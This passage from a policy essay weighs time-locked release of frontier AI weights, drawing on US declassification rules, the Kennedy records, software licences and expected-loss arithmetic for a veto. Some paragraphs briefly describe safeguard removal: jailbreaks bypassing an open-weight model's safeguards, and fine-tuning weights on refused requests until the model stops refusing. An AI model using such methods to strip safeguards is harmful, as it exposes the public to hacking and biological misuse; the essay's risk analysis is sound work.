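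Whoever holds the veto, it brings back the least fear if it can only postpone the release and the agreement caps the total delay. Without a cap, a supplier could ask for one extension after another. A ninety-day delay would give both governments time to test an alarming claim, tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA, or agree on a replacement, though it would not repair the model already on the recipient's disks. If they did none of these things, the recipient would get the same model in April instead of January.

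## Writing exceptions into an automatic rule

A supplier may accept a release date only if it comes with exceptions, which are grounds agreed in advance for keeping the file locked after that date. The United States has applied this kind of rule to its own secret records since 1995, and its experience with billions of pages shows how officials use such exceptions.

### The 25-year rule

Before 1995, most classified American records stayed secret until someone decided to release them. President Bill Clinton's *Executive Order 12958* (Federal Register, 1995) reversed this default. Classified records of permanent historical value would become declassified once they were 25 years old, whether or not anyone had reviewed them. The first batch was due in April 2000. Agencies now had to spend money to keep a record secret rather than to release it. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO),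 which supervises the classification system, described this in its *2000 Annual Report* as reversing "the resource burden".

Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, set out the version that agencies now use. Under section 3.3, a record opens on 31 December of the year in which it turns 25. An agency head can exempt specific information if its release "should clearly and demonstrably be expected to" do one of nine things:

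1. reveal an intelligence source, or weaken an intelligence method;
2. help someone develop, make or use weapons of mass destruction;
3. impair American code-making or code-breaking;
4. impair the use of advanced technology in an American weapon;
5. reveal war plans that are still in effect;
6. seriously harm relations with a foreign government;
7. make it harder to protect the president and other officials;
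8. seriously impair current emergency plans, or reveal current weaknesses in important systems;
9. violate a law or treaty that forbids automatic release at 25 years.

Several of these grounds should expire by themselves, because a war plan eventually goes out of effect and a weapon out of use.

An exempted record gets a new release date, no more than 50 years after the record was created. At 50 years, only two standing exemptions remain: the identities of human sources and key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction. Agencies can propose others in extraordinary cases. The remaining records are released at 75 years unless an appeals panel formally approves a further exemption.

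An agency must notify this panel at least a year before the release date. The agency has to describe the information, explain the danger and propose a new date or a verifiable event for release. If the panel refuses, the agency head can appeal to the president, and the information stays secret in the meantime.

Agencies can also exempt a whole file series, such as one office's operational files, if its contents "almost invariably" fall under the nine grounds. If a State Department memo quotes a CIA report, the memo is referred to the CIA, which has to clear its part too. These referrals reduce how much is released even when every agency is fairly open. If three agencies review the same pages and each independently clears 80%, all three clear only about 51%. Since 2009, an agency that leaves a referral from the National Declassification Center unanswered for a year has lost its right to object.

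Congress added another check in 1998, after reviewers accidentally released some information about nuclear weapons. Under the Kyl-Lott amendment, specially trained staff must go page by page through any file series that an agency has not certified as "highly unlikely" to contain such information. *Can We Finally See Those Records?* (David, 2013) found that very few series seemed to be certified. The check was the main reason the National Declassification Center expected to miss a 2013 deadline for a backlog of 361 million pages.

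### How the deadline moved

The first batch did not open in April 2000. Agencies had an estimated 1.5 billion pages to deal with, and David reports that virtually none of them released even old, low-level papers in bulk. They treated the date as a deadline for finishing their reviews. When they fell behind, Clinton moved it in 1999 to October 2001, or April 2003 for records that involved several agencies or intelligence sources. In 2003 George W. Bush moved it to the end of 2006, mainly to give agencies another three and a half years for the backlog, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Revisions to Executive Order 12958 on Classified National Security Information*.

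Bush's order also created extra delays that agencies could add together. David gives the example of a roll of army microfilm from 1962 that also concerned the State Department. It got five more years for being on film and three for involving two agencies, which moved its automatic declassification to the end of 2014.

As the 2006 deadline approached, the Information Security Oversight Office expected agencies to comply for about 98% of the records, a figure that included every record they had "declassified, appropriately exempted, referred or delayed". A recipient should make sure its agreement does not count a justified delay as a release.

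### What agencies released and withheld

The rule did release many records. Agencies declassified 204 million pages in the 1997 fiscal year, according to ISOO's *1997 Annual Report*. ISOO reported 100 million pages in its *2001 Annual Report*, 43 million in its *Report to the President 2003* and 28 million in its *Report to the President 2004*. The total fell while the deadline was being pushed back, but agencies had probably declassified the easiest records first, which may also explain some of the decline.

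For 2016, the National Archives reported that agencies reviewed 102.2 million pages and declassified 43.9 million, or 43%, leaving about 58 million classified. In 2017 they declassified 55% of 83.8 million pages, according to Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019), which adds that ISOO's next report gave no page totals. A rule with exceptions is harder to judge when nobody publishes how often officials use them.

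David estimates that agencies declassified about 1.3 billion pages from 1995 to 2011, out of perhaps 2.5 billion that the rule covered. He doubts the 1.3 billion figure because several agencies may have counted the same document. He also found that few high-level records had reached the public. The State Department declassified 84% of the pages it reviewed, while the CIA declassified 22%.

Some pages may have been kept secret for good reason, so these percentages do not show how many exemptions were unjustified. The FBI's exemption is a clearer example of one that was too broad. In October 1995, the FBI obtained a permanent exemption for all its records, on the grounds that releasing them would almost invariably violate a privacy law. The exemption meant that the FBI did not have to check whether it needed one so broad. By November 2006 it had given up the exemption, after a preliminary review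 of the files showed that it did not.

Most agencies also withheld a whole document if a single word in it was still secret. When someone requests a particular document, reviewers instead black out the secret parts and release the rest. In 2016, they released all or part of 85% of the pages they reviewed this way. Requested documents may be less sensitive, but the difference suggests that the all-or-nothing method withheld much harmless material.

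Obama's order was still in force in August 2025, when the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* mentioned work with White House staff on possible reforms. The order seems not to have been replaced by September 2026, when Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, was still asking Congress to write the rules into law and end the "endless interagency referral loop".

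The appeals panel can act quickly when influential people care about the outcome. *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (brogers, 2026) reported that on 1 September 2026 the panel was still reviewing a secret summary of the intelligence that presidents received before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government released the summary ten days later, on the 25th anniversary of the attacks. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026) describes nearly two decades of advocacy by the board, which can only advise. The anniversary and a letter to the president may have done more to secure the release than the panel's ordinary procedure.

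### The Kennedy assassination records

Congress wrote a stricter rule for records about the assassination of President John F. Kennedy. A law of 26 October 1992 required agencies to disclose them all in full within 25 years. The president could postpone a record's release only by certifying that it would do identifiable harm, for example to defence or intelligence, and that the harm outweighed the public interest. An independent board reviewed the records first. Walter (1995), a member of its staff, told the board in *New executive order on national security classification* that the law's standards were "far broader in favor of public release" than Clinton's new exemptions. The board could overrule agencies, subject to the president's decision, but it closed in 1998.

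On the deadline, 26 October 2017, Donald Trump released about 2,900 records and gave agencies another 180 days to review the rest. He wrote that he had no choice that day but to accept the redactions the agencies wanted, because the harm from disclosure might be irreversible. In April 2018 he released thousands more, many with passages still blacked out, and moved the deadline to October 2021.

Joe Biden then postponed it to December 2022, citing the pandemic. That month he released about 13,000 records and gave agencies until June 2023 to finish reviewing others. On 30 June 2023 he certified that some passages should stay secret longer. Agencies had drawn up plans listing events, such as the death of a named person, that would end the secrecy.

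In January 2025 Trump signed an order on the John F. Kennedy assassination records, which the American Presidency Project lists as also covering the records on Robert F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King. On 17 March he announced that the John F. Kennedy files would come out the next day. The National Archives then published tens of thousands of pages without the usual redactions, including the Social Security numbers of hundreds of people. Many were former congressional staff, and one was Joseph diGenova, a former lawyer for Trump's campaign. The government had to offer help against identity theft.

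Critics of exemptions can cite a 1961 memo in which Kennedy's adviser Arthur Schlesinger complained about the number of CIA officers working in embassies under diplomatic cover. Part of it had stayed secret for more than 60 years. The release of the Social Security numbers, which agencies had good reason to withhold, can be cited against automatic release, although it was ordered by a president and not triggered by an automatic rule. He gave the order at a day's notice, after more than seven years of postponements, and it removed the justified redactions along with the outdated ones.

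### A licence with a fixed change date

Some software companies use a dated rule with no exemption clause. Under the Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB introduced in 2016, anyone can read, copy and modify a program's source code, but using it in a working business may require the company's permission. Each version switches to an open-source licence on its change date, which under the current text is no later than four years after the company first publishes that version. HashiCorp adopted the licence in August 2023 and published version 1.6 of its Terraform software that October, so that version becomes open source by October 2027.

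Nobody has to approve the change, because users already have the code and a licence that includes the later permission. The company can choose different terms for its next version, but it cannot withdraw the existing copies or add a new condition to the old licence. Cockroach Labs moved new versions of its database to stricter terms in 2024, but the versions already published under the Business Source License kept their change dates.

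The closest equivalent for AI weights is a key locked only to a quicknet round, since the supplier cannot add an exception later either. But a software company takes a much smaller risk. Its code was readable from the start, so the change date affects only what people may legally do with it. The company can also expect a four-year-old version to have lost most of its commercial value. A supplier of weights reveals secret weights on the release date, and they may still be dangerous.

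The licence also depends on courts, because users who already have the code still need legal permission to use it. The recipient of a time-locked key, however, can open the file whatever a court decides.

### Drafting exceptions for a locked model

If the supplier would accept the consequences of releasing the model in any foreseeable circumstances, it should follow the software licence in allowing no exceptions. Otherwise it can use the mixed lock and state exactly when the nine institutions may withhold their shares.

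To justify an exception, the supplier should have to show what the model would enable that models already available do not. The American rule requires agencies to identify a specific danger, but file series exemptions let them avoid examining individual records. An access agreement should not allow a similar shortcut, such as an exception for every model above a certain size. It should also prohibit exceptions meant to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Obama's order forbids officials to keep information secret for these reasons, and a supplier of frontier AI would be tempted by both.

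Renewals need a limit because a reviewer who agreed once will often agree again. If the supplier can keep requesting 90-day delays until the reviewer refuses, and each request has an 80% chance of approval, the average number of delays is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so the average wait is 360 days. Allowing at most two delays reduces the average to 0.8 + 0.8² = 1.44 delays, or about 130 days, and limits the wait to 180 days. Each renewal should also require stronger grounds than the last, as the American exemptions do at 50 years.

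The reviewer should not belong to the supplier's government. The American appeals panel includes officials from the agencies that keep the secrets, and the final appeal goes to the president. Past presidents moved the general deadline whenever agencies fell behind. An access agreement should send every request for an exception to one outside panel, so that several ministries cannot each block the release. The panel must still exist on the release date, unlike the Kennedy review board, and the file should not stay locked while an appeal is pending.

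Finally, the agreement has to specify what happens if the panel doesn't rule on a request for delay in time. Suppose the panel has a 30% chance of missing its deadline and grants a fifth of the requests it does decide. If a missed deadline means release, a request has a 14% chance of delaying it. If the file stays locked instead, that chance rises to 44%, and most of the delays happen without any finding of danger. The one-year limit on referrals is a good precedent for treating a missed deadline as consent to release.

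For the release on 1 January 2029, the clause could work like this:

1. By 1 January 2028, the supplier names any danger it wants to rely on and gives the panel its evidence. After that date it may raise only dangers that it could not have known about.
2. The panel may delay the release only if the evidence clearly shows that this model would cause one of the listed harms.
3. A delay lasts 90 days, until 1 April 2029. The panel may renew it once, until 30 June, if it receives new evidence.
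4. The institutions' software withholds the shares only while it has a signed finding that has not expired. Without one, it sends them.

Both governments should have to agree to any change to these dates. They should also finish checking the model for private data before the supplier encrypts it.

The fourth step protects the recipient from a panel that stalls, but it also releases a dangerous model if the panel deadlocks. Like cancellation by consent, the clause therefore suits only a model whose release could not lead to mass deaths.

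## Choosing the delay and deciding whether to arm the release

The supplier arms the release by handing over the locked file and setting the locks to release the key unless somebody stops them. Before doing this, the supplier has to decide how long the file should stay locked and whether anyone should keep a veto. Both decisions depend on what people are likely to learn about the model during the delay and how useful the model will still be afterward.

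### What a veto is worth

Let *q* be the chance that somebody finds, before the release date, that the model is too dangerous to release. Let *s* be the chance that whoever holds the veto would then rightly use it, and *L* the loss if the release went ahead anyway. On average the veto saves *q* × *s* × *L*, so removing it pays only if

value of the added credibility > *q* × *s* × *L*.

Suppose *q* is 10%, *s* is 60% and *L* is 100 units, where a unit might be a billion dollars. The veto is then worth 0.1 × 0.6 × 100 = 6 units. Changing one input at a time gives:

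| Change | *q* | *s* | *L* | Value of the veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 60% | 100 | 6 |
| Danger less likely | 1% | 60% | 100 | 0.6 |
| Danger more likely | 30% | 60% | 100 | 18 |
| Hesitant veto-holder | 10% | 20% | 100 | 2 |
| Alert veto-holder | 10% | 90% | 100 | 9 |
| Smaller loss | 10% | 60% | 10 | 0.6 |
| Larger loss | 10% | 60% | 1,000 | 60 |

Credibility benefits the supplier only if it changes what the recipient does. Suppose the agreement is worth 40 units to the supplier, and the recipient has a 50% chance of signing with a veto in place. If removing the veto raises that chance to 70%, the supplier gains 0.2 × 40 = 8 units, which is more than the 6 units it expects to lose by giving up the veto. If the chance rises only to 55%, the gain is 2 units and the supplier should keep the veto. This check is rough because the supplier runs the risk only if the recipient signs,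 but a fuller calculation gives the same answer in both cases.

A veto-holder can also cancel the release of a safe model. Suppose this happens to *w* = 10% of safe releases, and that the supplier loses *D* = 30 units each time, perhaps because the recipient starts training again. The expected loss is (1 − *q*) × *w* × *D* = 0.9 × 0.1 × 30 = 2.7 units, which reduces the value of the veto from 6 to 3.3. A more cautious veto-holder who cancels 90% of dangerous releases and 40% of safe ones would prevent 9 units of expected loss but cause 10.8, so the supplier would do better with no veto.

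On the other side, a veto can catch a false release. If the trigger has a chance *f* of firing wrongly, the veto-holder catches a fraction *c* of these errors, and each uncaught error costs *F*, the veto saves another *f* × *c* × *F*. With a date trigger *f* is close to zero. With a loss-of-service trigger it depends on the length of the wait and the quality of the monitoring. If *f* is 2%, *c* is 80% and *F* is 50, this adds 0.8 units. Removing the veto then pays only if

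added credibility > *q* × *s* × *L* − (1 − *q*) × *w* × *D* + *f* × *c* × *F*,

which comes to 6 − 2.7 + 0.8 = 4.1 units.

Most of these inputs are guesses, though rehearsals can give a fair idea of *f*. Only the recipient knows how much a veto would discourage it, and it has a reason to exaggerate. Too few frontier models have had years of outside scrutiny to provide a track record for *q*.

*L* may be the hardest to estimate. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, describing it as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his argument from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights had leaked. By 30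 October, after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, he largely stood by this but was nervous about it. Informed people can differ this much about a model that already exists, so the supplier could easily be wrong by a factor of ten about one it will release in 2029.

It may therefore be more useful to solve for the *L* at which removing the veto stops being worthwhile. If the added credibility is worth 8 units, *q* is 10% and *s* is 60%, the simple inequality favours removing the veto only while *L* is below about 133 units, a little over three times the value of the whole agreement. A supplier that thinks a much larger disaster is plausible should keep a veto, even if it cannot quantify the loss.

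### What people learn after a model is finished

Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai, had similarly strong abilities. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the research group Epoch AI also ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

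Z.ai published the weights in August. At the end of October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that with about $1,000 of computing the model could build a web page that let an attacker read the files of anyone who visited it in Firefox. The model did this by working backwards from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Z.ai might have found this before the release if it had looked, but tests of the model alone would have missed it because the danger came partly from the way browsers receive updates. A supplier that locks a file in 2026 can't know what software people will run in 2029 or how well they will maintain it.

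Safeguards that work today may also be missing from the released model. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, on examples of it answering requests it normally refuses, and it gradually stops refusing. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove the guardrails of open-weight models, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that no lab can enforce a guardrail after people have downloaded the weights. Even without fine-tuning, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it. The supplier should therefore estimate *q* and *L* for the model without safeguards, which may be much more dangerous than the one its customers use.

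An automatic release gives up the option to postpone, which Anthropic used in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers. They were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also held back one model from full use by its own staff while it strengthened its monitoring. The six weeks in Johnson's headline refer to a separate decision to delay training the next model by at least that long, which no specific incident prompted, according to Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

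If Anthropic had promised one of the paused models to a foreign state under a time lock ending that month, the lock would have released the weights on schedule. Better classifiers would not have helped, since they run on the company's own computers. The pause is also some evidence about *s*, because a developer with a strong commercial reason to release was willing to wait, although this is one company's account of its own conduct. However, recipients trust a veto least when the supplier holds it.

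### How fast a locked model ages

Waiting also lets the model fall behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

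Other measures give longer gaps. Barry puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen.

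Suppose the supplier locks the best closed model on 6 December 2026 and open-weight models stay 93 days behind. They would catch up with it around 9 March 2027, almost 22 months before the file opens. With a ten-month lag, they would catch up in early October 2027, about 15 months before the file opens. In either case, the recipient would wait 757 days for the locked model when it could have downloaded an equally capable one for free more than a year earlier.

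The locked model would also be expensive to run for what it could do. According to an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. If that still holds, in 2029 the recipient would need at least 13 data-centre chips to run a terabyte model that a desktop computer had been able to match since late 2027.

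Ageing also reduces *L*, because releasing a model adds little danger once an equally capable model is freely available. But danger and usefulness may fall at different speeds. If open-weight models trail by three months in general and by six or seven in cybersecurity, a model locked in December 2026 would lose its general advantage around March 2027 but would still give attackers new capabilities until about June.

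The file would still have some value as insurance, because the companies that publish open weights have no obligation to the recipient and could stop publishing them. A recipient that refused to rely on Chinese models would also have to wait longer for a substitute, about six months at the present gap.

### If the agreement also stops open releases

A treaty that asks states to stop training frontier models might well forbid companies from publishing their weights, since otherwise any state could download a model it had agreed not to build. The locked file would then face far less competition from openly published models.

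In Raschka's scores, the closed leader gained up to 45 points between 9 June and 3 December 2026. As a crude projection, if closed and open models both kept rising at that rate, each would gain about another 193 points by 1 January 2029.

| Index score on 1 January 2029 | Everyone continues | Open releases stop | All frontier training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best closed model | About 561 | About 561 | 368 |
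| Best open-weight model | About 530 | 337 | 337 |
| Locked model | 368 | 368 | 368 |

The first column does not depend much on exactly how fast the index rises, which is unlikely to stay constant for two years. Even at a fifth of that rate, the best open-weight model would reach about 376 and overtake the locked one. If open releases stop, the locked model stays ahead of anything the recipient can download but falls further behind the supplier's own models. If all frontier training stops, the locked model hardly becomes outdated.

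The second and third columns apply only if the ban works everywhere. Successors to Kimi would keep appearing if China stayed out, as would successors to Ergo if the United States did. People could also keep improving the weights that are already public, so the 337 would probably rise slowly.

A ban raises both the danger and the value. The locked file might become the most capable set of weights outside the supplier's control, and a recipient that opened it could use it to restart its own programme or pass copies to others. If *L* is 10 units while open releases continue and 100 after they stop, the veto's value rises from 0.6 units to 6. The added credibility also rises, because a recipient with no good substitute would lose more from a cancellation. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

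### Choosing the length of the lock

A longer lock gives people more time to find problems. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of being too dangerous to release, and researchers would discover half of such dangers within 757 days, at a steady rate. This gives the earlier *q* of 10%. The table compares four delays under these assumptions, using a general lag of 93 days and a cybersecurity lag of six and a half months.

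| Delay | Dangers found in time | General ability against the best open-weight model | Cybersecurity ability against the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 8% | About level | 3 to 4 months ahead |
| 180 days | 15% | 3 months behind | About level |
| 365 days | 28% | 9 months behind | 5 to 6 months behind |
| 757 days | 50% | 22 months behind | 18 months behind |

With a 90-day delay, *q* is only 1.6% and the veto is worth just under one unit, because the veto-holder would rarely learn anything in time. If *L* stays at 100, the expected loss from the release without a veto is 20 units for either delay. A veto reduces this to 14 units with a 757-day delay, but only to 19 with a 90-day delay. A small value of *q* × *s* × *L* can therefore mean either that the model is probably safe or that nobody has had time to check, and the supplier should find out which before it gives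 up the veto.

While open releases continue, none of the delays in the table is good, because any wait long enough to reveal much about the model is also long enough for free models to overtake it. If open releases stop, the last two columns no longer apply, and the model keeps its whole lead over free alternatives through two years of testing.

### Renewed locks, guarded facilities and staged release

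The supplier can keep the locked model fairly current by replacing it. Suppose it hands over a new locked file every 90 days, and the nine institutions from the earlier examples hold shares of each file's key. If a replacement arrives and passes inspection within 120 days of a file's handover, the institutions erase their shares of the old file's key. Otherwise, they send those shares to the recipient at 120 days. If the supplier stops sending replacements, the recipient waits between 30 and 120 days and then gets a model that was handed over 120 days earlier. A cut-off in March 2027 would no longer leave the recipient with an unreadable file for 21 months.

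Each renewal gives the supplier a chance to repair mistakes. If it finds a danger in the latest model, it can offer a safer one of similar ability before the 120 days run out. The supplier can also move to stronger encryption each time, provided the institutions erase the old shares. By the end of 2028 the recipient would have nine locked files on its disks. If each had an independent 1% chance of opening improperly, the chance of at least one doing so would be almost 9%.

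A shorter delay exposes the supplier's newer secrets. Releasing a model handed over four months ago is a much greater commercial loss than releasing one from two years ago, and researchers have had less time to examine it. Locking only models that have already been in public use for six months would give researchers more time, but such a model would usually be no better than a free one.

The supplier could instead limit where the weights end up. A lock that only a named recipient can open does not prevent theft after it is opened. To reduce that risk, the key could go only to machines in a guarded data centre that both sides had inspected, where the recipient's users could send requests but nobody could copy the weights out. The supplier's classifiers could run there too. Suppose the release would do 100 units of harm if the weights leaked to the world, and 20 if they did not leak but the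 recipient misused them. If the chance of a leak is 30% in the recipient's ordinary data centres and 5% in the guarded one, the average harm falls from 44 units to 24.

Somebody has to guard the facility. If it is in the recipient's territory, the recipient's army can seize it. If it is in a neutral country, that country can cut the connection, so the recipient again depends on a host's goodwill. A facility in the recipient's own territory, with foreign inspectors and an alarm, would probably suit a recipient that wants reliable service and does not particularly want to own the weights.

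In a staged release, more people get access at each step. The limited release of Mythos Preview gave defenders about five months before an open-weight model with similar abilities appeared. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, used much shorter stages. On 23 October 2026, it opened the model to API customers and promised the full weights by 4 November, as Willison (2026) recorded that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Raschka's chart shows that the weights came out on 4 November. So a developer can keep a dated promise without any lock, at least when the date is 12 days away and publishing weights is part of its business.

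An access guarantee could have stages, with API service from the start, a guarded facility after a year and readable weights after two. Each stage would show how people use and misuse the model before the next one begins. That knowledge protects outsiders even if no one can cancel the later stages, because software companies can repair what early users break. But it can prevent a dangerous release only if someone can still stop the last stage.

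### Whether to arm the release at all

The best argument for arming the release is that refusing may be more dangerous. A state that doesn't get a guarantee may keep building its own frontier models, and the supplier has no veto over those. In the example, an armed release without a veto has an expected loss of 20 units. If the state's own programme had a 25% chance of causing the same harm, the expected loss without an agreement would be 25 units. If the chance were below 20%, arming would have the higher expected loss. The decision therefore depends on how careful the state's developers would be, which the supplier is badly placed to judge and may be tempted to underrate.

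A second argument is that secrecy is short-lived anyway. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had concluded that AI's hacking abilities could no longer be confined to well-meaning users. On this view, an automatic release hastens something that would happen anyway, and a fixed date at least tells defenders when to be ready. But defenders found thousands of flaws with Mythos Preview, which suggests that even a few months matter, so the argument supports a late release better than one that nobody can veto. The argument is also much weaker if open releases stop.

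The main argument against arming the release is that the harm is permanent and the evidence often arrives late. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that people are more likely to keep control of a model if its developers withhold it at signs of trouble, whether by choice or obligation. An armed release without a veto removes that protection for the locked model, even if the supplier is responsible.

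There are also cheaper ways to reassure the recipient. As long as companies keep publishing open weights, it can store copies of the best models, buy enough chips to run them and keep a small group of engineers who can adapt them. This protects it against a cut-off from the first day, with no trigger to argue about and no cryptography that might fail. It leaves the recipient three to seven months behind the frontier, compared with two years for the 757-day file.

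So a long automatic lock seems hardly worth arming while open releases continue. Renewed locks could still appeal to a recipient for which those months are critical, if the supplier can accept losing a nearly current model. Under an agreement that does stop open releases, a 757-day lock makes more sense, because the supplier can test the model for two years while the model stays ahead of anything the recipient could download. The tests are useful only if someone can act on the results, so the supplier should give third parties a narrow veto and accept some loss of credibility. If it cannot find third parties whom both governments trust, it should lock a weaker model, even though the recipient will give up less in return.
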